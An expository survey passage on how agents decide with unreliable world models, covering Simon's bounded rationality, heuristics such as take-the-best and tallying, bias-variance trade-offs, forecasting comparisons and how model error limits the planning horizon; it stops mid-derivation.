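# How learned agents act when their world models are unreliable

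## World models, local cues and simple rules

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. People and animals have world models, as do many robots and programs that learn from data. Almost all of these models are incomplete or partly wrong, but the agent must still act. Research on bounded rationality, which began in economics and psychology in the 1950s, examines how agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power can make good decisions. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem whenever they deploy an agent in situations its training did not cover. Researchers in both fields study when an agent can do well by relying on accurate local cues and simple rules, and when that fails.

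Suppose a walker is heading for a village across the hills with a twenty-year-old map. Since it was printed, a flood has washed away a footbridge and a farmer has moved two paths, but every junction has an accurate signpost. If she plans her whole route on the map, she may walk for an hour to a river she cannot cross. If she ignores the map and follows the signs to the village, she will get there without needing to know anything about the land in between. This works only if the signs are correct, stand at every junction and name her destination. If a sign is missing, or she is heading for a farm that isn't signposted, the map becomes useful again because most of it is still accurate.

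### Models, policies and cues

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes an agent's situation in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. At time t the world is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The next state follows from the environment's dynamics, a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may leave out much of the state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, whether written or learned. Zhu writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of each action given the task g and the history hₜ of observations and actions so far. For the walker, the dynamics are the facts about which path leads where, and her world model is her copy of those facts, partly on paper and partly in her head. Researchers also use the term more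 loosely, and Zhu applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.

"Take the path signed to the village" is a reactive policy because it picks an action from the current observations without simulating consequences. A planner uses a world model to compare the predicted results of several actions before acting, as the walker does when she traces three routes on the map and picks the shortest. Many systems combine planning with frequent observation. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller plans some steps ahead, carries out only the first action, then observes again and replans. This corrects small errors as they arise, but as long as the map still shows the missing bridge, each new plan may still cross it.

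The terms model-based and model-free describe how an agent learns, not whether it plans or reacts when it acts. Model-based learning builds an explicit world model and uses it to choose actions. Model-free learning derives a policy, or estimates of expected reward, directly from experience without building such a model. An agent can learn a world model, practise on experience simulated inside it, and end up with a reactive policy. That policy chooses actions without simulating anything, but it may still carry errors from the world model.

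A local cue is a signal that the agent can observe here and now and that indicates which action is good. Examples include the signpost and, for a fielder running to catch a ball, the angle at which the fielder sees it. Psychologists grade cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer among the cases where it points to any answer. Suppose a walker passes sixty junctions and finds a legible sign at fifty. If following the signs would take her the right way at forty-five of those fifty, their validity is 45/50, or 0.9. The ten junctions without a legible sign do not count, so a highly valid cue can still leave the agent without guidance for part of the way. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. The walker's rule is a heuristic because it ignores the map, the slope and the position of the sun.

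### Three ways for a model to be unreliable

The walker's map is wrong about the dynamics, meaning how the world changes. According to the map, walking on at the river leads to the far bank, but it actually leads into the water. Agents that learn their dynamics from data have this problem when the data are sparse or out of date. Zhu gives the simple case of a system that obeys sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ + wₜ, where s is the state, a is the action, w is random noise, and the engineer does not know the matrices A and B. The engineer estimates them by least squares, choosing the values that best predict each recorded state from the state and action before it. The fit can be poor for kinds of motion that the record hardly contains.

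An agent can also be wrong about where it is. Suppose the walker has a perfect map but is standing in fog at one of two junctions that look alike. If she picks the wrong junction on the map, her predictions will be correct for that junction but not for the one where she is standing. Engineers handle this with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far. They revise it in two steps. The prediction step finds the new probability of each state by multiplying the old probability of every previous state by the chance of moving from there to the new state, then adding the results. The update step multiplies each new probability by p(oₜ | sₜ), the chance of making the current observation in that state, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A signpost can therefore help the walker work out which junction she is at, as well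 as showing her which way to go.

Acting on a single best guess is sometimes safe. Zhu notes that for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the optimal controller treats its estimate of the state as if it were the true state. In other settings, the agent's uncertainty matters. A walker who is 90% sure she is on the valley path, but might be on one that ends at a cliff, should not walk as if she were certain.

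An agent can also have a correct model, know its own position, and use the model badly. In chess, both players know the rules exactly and see the whole board. Herbert Simon, the social scientist who introduced the term bounded rationality, estimated in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to solve the game exactly. Every player therefore uses the model only in part, and may look too few steps ahead (a short planning horizon) or spend time on the wrong lines, mistakes that a more accurate rulebook would not prevent.

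An agent can take a wrong turn because its model has the wrong dynamics, because it is wrong about its current state, or because it uses a sound model poorly. These causes can look the same from outside, so finding the right one requires changing one thing at a time. Suppose a walker takes a wrong turn while following a map. If a corrected map fixes the error, the dynamics were wrong. If she needs to be shown where she is on the map, the state was wrong. If ten more minutes with the same map are enough, she was using it poorly. A signpost helps in all three cases because whoever put it up knew the route, it identifies the junction, and she can read it in a second.

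### Limited agents in structured environments

Simon's chess estimate is part of a larger argument against "economic man", the decision-maker of economic theory, who knows the relevant facts, has a settled order of preferences and can calculate which available action ranks highest. Simon wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms really have. In his notation, an agent has a set A of possible actions and may consider only some of them. Each action a can lead to any outcome in a set Sₐ, and V(s) is the value of outcome s. To maximise expected value, the agent needs a probability for every outcome of every action. Simon instead lets V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, divided at the agent's "aspiration level". The agent looks for a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then takes the first action it finds whose possible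 outcomes all lie in S′. Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game chess positions and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

Simon's other main example is a man selling his house, who must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. The lowest offer he should accept on a given day equals the price he can expect to get by waiting and choosing well afterwards. To work that out, he needs nearly complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without this information starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees what people offer. Similarly, an aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not, so the search tends to end with something acceptable.

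Simon appealed to common experience, and to the lack of evidence that anyone performs the classical calculations in choices of any complexity, but he did not claim to have shown that people decide this way. His rule still needs Sₐ, the agent's idea of what each action can lead to. An agent whose model of the dynamics is wrong can choose an action because every outcome it expects is satisfactory, and be mistaken about those outcomes. Simon allowed for gathering information to refine Sₐ, but the 1955 procedure mainly addresses poor use of a model rather than errors in it.

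Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon's promised sequel on the environment appeared in 1956. In it he imagined an animal with a single need, food, on bare ground with heaps of food scattered over it. The animal can see only a short way and can go only so long between meals. It wanders until it sees a heap and then walks to it. Its survival depends on how densely the food is scattered relative to how far it can see and how long it can go without eating. Where food is plentiful enough, the animal does well without a map. Simon called this behavior satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

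Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues later built a research programme around the match between rules and environments. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) define ecological rationality as good decision-making by mental mechanisms whose structure exploits how information is structured in the environment. They borrow Simon's image of a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the computing capacity of the actor. On this view, a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which the agent uses it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison, a bird that picks insects off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air when many insects are on plants and few are in flight.

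Todd and Gigerenzer build heuristics from a rule for searching, a rule for stopping and a rule for deciding. Their heuristic Take The Best goes through cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that favours an option and chooses that option. Such a rule saves effort and, for statistical reasons, can sometimes predict better than a fuller model. This approach risks being circular, because one could call any rule that happens to work well matched to its environment. To avoid this, Todd and Gigerenzer propose simulating the heuristic, working out mathematically which environments suit it, and only then testing whether people use it there.

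Todd and Gigerenzer, critics of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's heuristics-and-biases school, describe it as comparing people's judgements with the laws of probability and logic and treating systematic departures as errors. Ecological rationality instead evaluates judgements by their results in a particular environment, so a habit that is an error in one environment can be a sound rule in another.

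### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view from engineering. In two 1991 papers, *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason*, he argued that a robot does better to consult the world than a stored description of it, because the world is its own best model. He contrasted this approach with that of Shakey, a mobile robot that engineers at the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A computer turned Shakey's camera images into statements in formal logic, and a planning program used them to work out a series of actions. Brooks argued that Shakey succeeded because its builders had kept the rooms nearly bare and carefully lit, and had painted the faces of the blocks in different colours.

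In the early 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA funded a vehicle meant to drive itself along a paved road. The first programs used camera images to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but the models were sometimes absurdly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University then dropped the three-dimensional model. Their programs identified the road in the image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove themselves this way. The example shows that a local cue can work better than a bad model when the cue is always in view, though the account comes from an advocate of the simpler approach and computer vision was weak at the time.

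Some readers took Brooks to want no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him on that criticism and on the assumption he was attacking, that an agent needs an objective model in which every object in the world has a counterpart. A set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, *Brooks: Intelligence without Representation*, explains the slogan as continual sensing but allows that language, problem solving, reasoning and memory may need representations. Continual sensing is similarly limited for the walker when she has to decide today whether she can be home by dark tomorrow, because no signpost in front of her helps with that decision.

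In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni objected that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He proposed also studying them in operating systems and databases. For a software agent, a file listing or an error message can be as immediate a cue as the edge of a road is for a robot.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The theorem that a controller may treat its estimate of the state as the truth applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The proof that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a world model also applies only to agents that meet its premises. Observation is needed to determine whether a given animal or program meets these conditions.

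Experiments show what causes a subject's mistakes because the experimenter changes one cue and keeps everything else the same. But mazes, quizzes and simulated grids are small, with few cues and short tasks, so a cause that has a strong effect there may matter little where many other things vary.

Even in a good experiment, successful behaviour does not prove that an agent has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. They look for mechanisms inside the network instead. An analyst checks whether a simple function, often a linear one, can recover the state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, from the network's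 internal activity. The analyst also checks that no equally simple function can recover that state from the raw input, since otherwise the network need not have learned it. The analyst then alters the internal activity and watches the output to see whether the network uses what it represents. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so a network could pass their test by representing the current state without predicting how an action would change it.

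Records of systems in use show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes show its consequences. They are weak evidence about causes because nobody controlled the conditions, several things may have gone wrong together, and companies choose much of what they publish. For example, when a delivery robot drives into a trench, the log may well show that the trench was missing from its map. But it will seldom show whether a newer map, a more accurate estimate of the robot's position or another second of planning would have prevented the accident.

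## Why a simple rule can predict better than a fuller model

An agent that learns its world model from data has seen only a limited number of cases. A fuller model requires the agent to estimate more quantities from those cases, so its predictions depend more on chance features of the sample. A simple rule has little or nothing to estimate, so its predictions vary less from sample to sample, but they may be wrong in a way that more data will never correct. Statisticians can compare these two kinds of error exactly.

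### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose an agent wants to predict a quantity y = f(x) + ε, where x is what it observes, f is the true relation between x and y, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The agent fits a model to a training sample and uses it to make a prediction ĝ(x). A different sample would have given a different ĝ(x), and ḡ(x) stands for the average over all the samples the agent might have drawn. The error on a new case is

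y − ĝ(x) = [f(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − ĝ(x)] + ε

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squared terms and three cross terms. The cross terms all average to zero, because ḡ(x) − ĝ(x) averages to zero by definition, ε averages to zero, and the noise in the new case is independent of the training sample. This leaves

expected squared error = [f(x) − ḡ(x)]² + E[(ĝ(x) − ḡ(x))²] + σ²

which is squared bias plus variance plus noise. Bias is the amount by which the model is off on average across samples. Variance measures how widely its predictions scatter from one sample to the next. No model can remove the noise.

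Suppose a full model has squared bias 0 and variance 9, and a simple rule has squared bias 4 and variance 1. Leaving out noise, which adds the same amount to both, the full model's error is 9 and the simple rule's is 5. The simple rule therefore predicts better, even though the full model is right on average. Variance usually shrinks in inverse proportion to sample size, while the simple rule's bias stays the same. With twice the data, both errors are 4.5. With ten times the data, the full model's error is 0.9 and the simple rule's is 4.1, so the full model predicts better.

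The simple rule eventually loses its advantage if the agent can keep collecting relevant data. The advantage may last if the environment keeps changing, because old cases stop being informative and the useful sample never grows.

The formula applies to numerical predictions. When an agent only has to pick the better of two options, an error matters only if it reverses their ranking, so the agent can use a rule that is badly wrong about amounts and still choose correctly.

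### Take-the-best and tallying

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) illustrates two well-known rules with a football match between Germany and England. A forecaster has four cues: league position, recent goals, which team is at home, and the result of their last meeting.

With take-the-best, she ranks the cues by their validity in past matches, then checks them in order until one favours a team, and picks that team. If none does, she guesses. Suppose her order is league position, recent goals, home ground, last meeting. The teams are level in the league, but Germany has scored more goals recently, so she picks Germany. She never looks at the other two cues, both of which favour England.

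Tallying counts every cue equally. One cue favors Germany and two favor England, so a forecaster who tallies picks England. She does not have to rank the cues, but she must know which team each one favors, for example that playing at home helps.

The usual alternative to these rules is multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue and allows for overlap between cues. A team near the top of the league has usually scored many goals, so those two cues overlap. Take-the-best and tallying ignore this overlap, which can bias their predictions, but estimating it from a few matches adds variance. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) credit Dawes and Corrigan (1974) with an early demonstration that equal weights can, under some conditions, predict more accurately than weights fitted by least squares.

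### When one cue is enough

In some environments, take-the-best makes the same choices as a full weighted sum. Suppose three yes-or-no cues have true weights of 4, 2 and 1. Each cue scores +1 when it favours option A, −1 when it favours option B and 0 when it favours neither.

| Cue with weight 4 | Cue with weight 2 | Cue with weight 1 | Weighted sum | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
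| +1 | −1 | −1 | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1, choose A | A | B |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 4 − 2 + 1 = +3, choose A | A | A |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 − 1 = +1, choose A | A | tie |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1, choose B | B | B |

The weights of the two lower cues add up to 3, so those cues can never outweigh the top cue. If the options are level on the top cue, the cue with weight 1 cannot outweigh the cue with weight 2. Such weights are non-compensatory, meaning that each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it, or wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 fail this condition. When the top cue favours A and the others favour B, the sum is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the weighted sum selects B while take-the-best still selects A. Equal weights also fail the condition, and in that case tallying makes the same choices as the weighted sum.

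The guarantee also requires yes-or-no cues. If cues can take any value between 0 and 1, an option that leads by 0.1 on the top cue gains only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than the 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 it loses if it trails by 0.9 on the cue with weight 2.

Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) connect this to the error formula in *Ecological rationality and economics*. Where a one-reason rule and the weighted sum always choose alike, the rule has no more bias than the sum, so the two differ only in variance. However, this compares the rule only with a linear model, and if the true relation is not linear, both can be wrong.

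### Dominance and Tetris

An agent may not even need to rank the cues. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one cue and worse on none. A weighted sum then gives the dominant option a higher score whatever the size of the weights, as long as the agent knows whether higher or lower values are better on each cue.

Cumulative dominance also uses the order of the weights. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) compares two piles of coins. One holds six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins. The other holds three, five and one. Neither pile dominates in the simple sense, because the first has more one-dollar and ten-cent coins but the second has more fifty-cent coins. Counting the coins from the most valuable type down gives running totals of 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. The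 first pile is ahead at every stage, so anyone who knows the order of the coins' values can tell that it is worth more, without knowing the values themselves.

Şimşek measured how often these conditions hold in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and ecology. The task was to say which of two objects scored higher on some criterion. If tied pairs are included, simple dominance held for an average of 25% of pairs with the original numerical cues and 51% after Şimşek converted the cues to yes-or-no form. Cumulative dominance held for 58% and 87%, respectively.

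Strictly non-compensatory weights were much rarer. They made up 17% of the fitted models on yes-or-no data, and 32 of the datasets had almost none. Yet the first cue that separated two objects agreed with the full weighted sum in 93% of yes-or-no pairs and 83% of numerical ones. The lower cues can reverse that cue's prediction only if enough of them point the other way, which seldom happened in these data.

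Tetris shows how this applies to an agent that has to act many times in a row. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time into a grid. The player turns and shifts each piece before it lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room left. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) puts the number of possible states at about 7 × 2²⁰⁰. Even if the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance, clearing the most rows is an NP-complete problem, so no efficient general method is known. Most programs therefore score each possible placement on a few features, such as how many holes it leaves and how high the piece lands, and choose the placement with the highest weighted sum.

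In *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016), Şimşek and colleagues asked how often a player needs those weights. A falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. According to Algorta and Şimşek, removing dominated placements reduced the median to 3, and using cumulative dominance reduced it to 1. In at least half of the positions, a player who knew only whether each feature helps or hurts, and how the features rank in importance, had a single candidate left. The player still needs a small world model to predict how the grid will look once the piece lands, but it does not have to simulate later pieces.

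*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* judged placements by the evaluation function of BCTS, a strong Tetris program, so "easy" means easy to agree with BCTS. One reviewer for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the paper appeared, worried that the result came from good features. The reviewer argued that anyone who has played the game can see why fewer holes are better, and that choosing is unsurprisingly easy once people have supplied such features. Another reviewer asked whether any linear function with random weights would behave similarly.

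The history of Tetris programs supports the worry about features. The early learning programs that Algorta and Şimşek review cleared about 30 to 6,800 rows per game. Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, then chose six features and set their weights by trial and error. He gave the number of holes a weight of −4 and every other feature a weight of +1 or −1, which is close to tallying. His program cleared 660,000 rows on average. Scores from different versions of the game are hard to compare because small rule changes alter them greatly, but a gap this large suggests that most of the skill lay in choosing the features.

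### Forecasting contests

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced take-the-best in 1996. They tested it on questions about which of two German cities has more inhabitants, with cues such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. Surprisingly, it predicted about as well as multiple regression, which uses every cue. Later comparisons used cross-validation, which fits each method on some cases and scores it on others. This matters because a flexible model can fit the cases it has seen very closely and still predict new ones badly. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite Gigerenzer and Brighton's 2009 paper among the work showing that take-the-best can beat multiple regression under this test. They explain the result with the formula above. In many environments the simple rule has little or no extra bias, so its lower variance gives it a smaller total error.

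Sample size can reverse the result. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed house prices from an earlier contest, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression with 20 training cases and worse with 100, as in the worked example.

Google Flu Trends is often cited because it drew on so much data and still predicted worse than a simple rule. It estimated the percentage of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates correlated at 0.97 with official figures in a test over 2007 and 2008, but it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. After Google expanded the model to about 160 variables, it overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed it in 2015.

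*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters to estimate. The rule predicts that the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness this week will equal last week's figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Google's model had learned from years of data to associate flu with winter, but swine flu spread in summer. Searches made out of curiosity after news reports may also have distorted its predictions. The last-value rule lagged a week behind any change, but then adjusted to it fully.

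The rule and Google Flu Trends differed in their data as well as their complexity, because the rule used last week's official count and Google Flu Trends used searches. A fairer test of simplicity gives both methods the same input. Katsikopoulos and colleagues ran such a test with a two-parameter regression that also used only last week's count, and the regression performed almost exactly as well as the rule. They also repeated the analysis with the CDC's initial reports, which the CDC later revises, because forecasters would have had only those at the time. The average errors were then 0.24 points for the regression, 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends, although the regression's error was larger than the rule's in more than half of the weeks.

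Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules. But she doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate, and asks whether adaptability does. The results support her view, because the rule and the regression both adapt every week and did about equally well. In a reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues developed another rule, the trend-recency heuristic, as a further example of building forecasting programs from insights about human decisions.

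Other comparisons do not depend on the two methods having different inputs. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that shops and airlines use to predict whether a past customer will buy again. It predicts that customers will return if they have bought something within a set number of months, and that they won't otherwise. With a limit of nine months, the rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, against 27% for a standard statistical model of repeat buying. For a clothing firm the error rates were 17% and 25%, and for an online CD shop the two methods tied. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 97 published comparisons in which complex methods increased forecasting error by 27% on average. That average does not show in which environments a complex method would have been the better choice.

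### Heuristics as very strong priors

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded from results like these that when a simple rule predicts better, a mind would gain nothing from a complex strategy even if thinking took no effort. Parpart and colleagues disagree. They think ordinary regression predicts worse because it gives a small sample too much weight, and that it should give the sample less weight without discarding any of it.

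Their argument starts from ridge regression, a standard method that chooses the weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y holds the outcomes, X holds the cue values, and θ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ pulls all the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior belief, held before seeing any data, that each weight lies near zero, with a spread η that shrinks as θ grows.

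Parpart and colleagues then assume that the forecaster knows each cue's direction, so they cut off the half of each prior that has the wrong sign. As η shrinks, the prior overwhelms the data. Because every cue has the same prior, every weight then averages about 0.8η. Three weights of 0.008 lead to the same choices as three weights of 1, so the forecaster is now tallying. With a second model, Parpart and colleagues prove a similar result for take-the-best. The heuristics and ordinary regression are therefore opposite extremes of a range of models that differ in the strength of the prior.

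Models with a prior of medium strength predicted best in all 20 datasets used to test the tallying version of this scale, whatever the size of the training sample. Earlier researchers had used the same datasets to show the strength of heuristics. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying, because it was given the cue directions and could not get them wrong. When the methods had to learn the directions from data, heuristics again beat regression in some comparisons.

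This refutes the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself, but it does not show that an agent should avoid simple rules. A Bayesian model is guaranteed to make the best use of any sample only if it is correctly specified, and an agent with an unreliable world model can't be sure that its model is. The agent also has to choose the strength of its prior before it sees the test cases, whereas the simulations find the best strength by scoring every setting on those cases. An agent that chooses badly could do worse than one that tallies. The proof also does not account for how much computation each method needs.

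Regularised models, which include a penalty like the one in ridge regression, are a fairer comparison than regression with no prior. Şimşek used such a model, with the penalties tuned by cross-validation. A rule that decides by the first cue that separates the options had a median accuracy of 96% of the model's on numerical data and 100% on yes-or-no data. Across the numerical datasets, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 111% of the model's. The simple rule seldom beat the regularised model, but it usually came close while using much less information.

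### An equivalence claim from active inference

In the June preprint *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) proposes another link between heuristics and Bayesian reasoning. The proposal uses active inference, a framework in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In Bogdan's version, the agent is unsure how reliable its own evidence is. From each cue it learns about both the answer and that reliability. The first kind of learning counts in favour of checking a cue, and the second counts against it. After a certain number of cues, the second outweighs the first and the agent stops looking. Bogdan claims that take-the-best and this agent carry out the same computation.

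The exact form of the claim requires what Bogdan calls Descending Dominance, which is the non-compensatory condition again. A cue with validity v has log-odds of log(v / (1 − v)), and each cue's log-odds must exceed the sum of all the lower ones. Validities of about 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73 meet the condition, with log-odds of 4, 2 and 1, but more ordinary validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 do not, because their log-odds are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85, and the first is less than the sum of the other two. When the condition holds, any agent that starts with no preference and adds up log-odds will make the same choice as take-the-best, whether it reads one cue or all of them. This result does not depend on free energy, and Bogdan notes that the agent's uncertainty about its own reliability is not part of the condition.

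That uncertainty does affect when the agent stops, but here the agent resembles take-the-best less closely. Take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the options, while Bogdan's agent stops at the number of cues that minimises expected free energy. In a simple model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of the 1,875 settings Bogdan tried, mostly where one cue was nearly perfect and the rest were nearly useless. In one check of the continuous model used for the main theorem, the agent stopped after five of 30 cues when uncertainty was high.

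The claim depends on penalizing changes in the agent's beliefs about its own reliability. An agent designed only to maximize correct answers has no reason to include this penalty, and Bogdan accepts that the result would no longer hold if expected utility replaced expected free energy. The preprint also reports an experiment on language models, which could support the prediction that long reasoning sometimes hurts performance but would not justify the penalty.

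### Knowing which cue to trust

Every rule in this comparison depends on knowledge from outside the rule. To use dominance or tallying, an agent must know whether a higher value on each cue favors an option or counts against it. Take-the-best also requires a ranking of the cues. The shop's rule for past customers needs a cutoff in months, and experienced managers chose the figure of nine. In Şimşek's study, the one-cue rule took its cue directions and ranking from the fitted regression, so the study shows that the rule needed little of the regression, but the regression had to be fitted first. This reliance on part of a world model to choose the rule is the selection problem, and it means that the rule alone doesn't deserve the credit for good predictions.

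An agent can learn some of this knowledge from little data. Suppose two cues have true validities of 0.75 and 0.70. After the agent has seen each cue point to an answer 20 times, its estimates will have standard errors of about 0.10, so it will often rank the cues in the wrong order. It would need about 640 cases for each cue to make the gap of 0.05 as large as two standard errors of the difference. But confusing two cues that are almost equally good reduces accuracy only slightly. Putting a useless cue at the top reduces it much more, and about 28 cases for each cue are enough to separate a validity of 0.75 from one of 0.50 by the same standard. A rough ranking therefore takes much less data than a precise set of weights. People can also supply the directions of cues. Lichtenberg (2019) built directions into statistical models by regularisation, and gave the example that most Tetris players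 would agree that holes are bad.

It is hard to know whether a few cues are enough. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) formalizes this problem for games with a fixed number of moves, as deciding whether some set of at most k inputs is sufficient for choosing the first move. The value of a move depends on the positions that can follow it when each side picks its best reply. Whether a short list of inputs is sufficient therefore depends on the dynamics of the whole game, and an agent with an unreliable world model may get the answer wrong. The agent can instead test the short list and measure how well it performs, as the forecasting contests do, but the results hold only for environments like the one it was tested in.

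Hertwig and colleagues say that explaining how people learn which structures their environment has is still an open challenge, separate from whether people use these particular rules. They also discuss an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who expects simple rules to fail against opponents who adapt to them, because catching a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. An opponent can make a cue invalid by learning to fake it. Take-the-best is particularly vulnerable because it stops at the first cue that separates the options and never checks others that might contradict it. For example, if a prankster has turned a signpost round, a walker who reads only the sign will discover the mistake when she arrives at the wrong village. If she also knows that her village is to the north, so the evening sun should be on her left, she may notice at the junction.

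## What theory says about acting over many steps with a wrong model

The forecasting contests tested one prediction at a time, but a walker crossing the hills makes a series of choices, each of which determines where she makes the next. If she plans the whole route in advance, she predicts the result of each step from the predicted result of the one before, so an early mistake can make every later prediction wrong.

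### Compounding error

Compounding error is the growth of prediction error when an agent feeds a model's output back in as its next input. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, and its errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a two-step forecast is right throughout is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For 14 steps it is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, and for 50 steps it is about 0.08. To get a whole 50-step forecast right half the time, the model would have to be right at about 98.6% of single steps.

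Real errors are seldom independent. A wrong prediction may put the model in a state the agent has never visited, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Whether errors grow or die out also depends on the environment. Suppose a quantity stays constant, but the model multiplies it by 1.02 at each step. After 35 steps the prediction is twice the true value. If the quantity instead halves at each step and the model multiplies it by 0.52, the error is 2% of the starting value after one step and less than 0.1% after ten.

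Observing the real state after each step keeps errors from carrying over into later predictions. Suppose that a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95 and that a forecast, once wrong, stays wrong. If the agent forecasts all 14 steps at the start, it will have the state right at an average of 9.7 of them (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴). If it observes the state after every step and predicts only the next one, it will be right at an average of 13.3 with the same model, because each prediction starts from the true state.

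Replanning helps only if the agent can see the state accurately and its mistakes don't prevent it from continuing. An agent that looks 14 steps ahead to choose its next action still relies on a 14-step forecast, no matter how often it replans.

A reactive policy makes no forecast, so it has no prediction error to compound, but its wrong actions can still add up. A walker who reads 95% of signposts correctly has less than an even chance of passing 14 junctions without a wrong turn. A wrong turn loses her only a few minutes if the next junction also has a sign to her village, but it can leave her with nothing to guide her if the signs stand only along the main route.

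### How far ahead to plan

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines how far ahead an agent should plan when it has estimated its model from data. It measures the planning horizon by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, so distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

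The task has its own discount factor, γₑ, which determines how well the agent has really done, but the agent may plan with a smaller one. It tries every action in every state n times, estimates the dynamics from the results and adopts the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. The planning loss is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both measured in the real environment with γₑ, from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and the agent knows them, then with probability at least 1 − α

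loss ≤ Rmax (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √(L / 2n)

where L = log(2|S||A||Π| / α), |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ under some dynamics.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from not looking far enough ahead. It would remain even if the model were perfect, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The part after the plus sign is the loss from model error, which shrinks as the agent collects data and grows as the agent looks further ahead.

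The trade-off is easier to see in terms of horizons. With Hₑ = 1/(1 − γₑ), the cost of short sight simplifies to Rmax(Hₑ − H), and the bound becomes

loss ≤ Rmax (Hₑ − H) + 2Rmax H² √(L / 2n)

Each extra step of planning removes a fixed amount of short sight, but the cost of model error grows with the square of the horizon. If L is treated as a constant, setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives the horizon at which the bound is lowest:

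H = ¼ √(2n / L)

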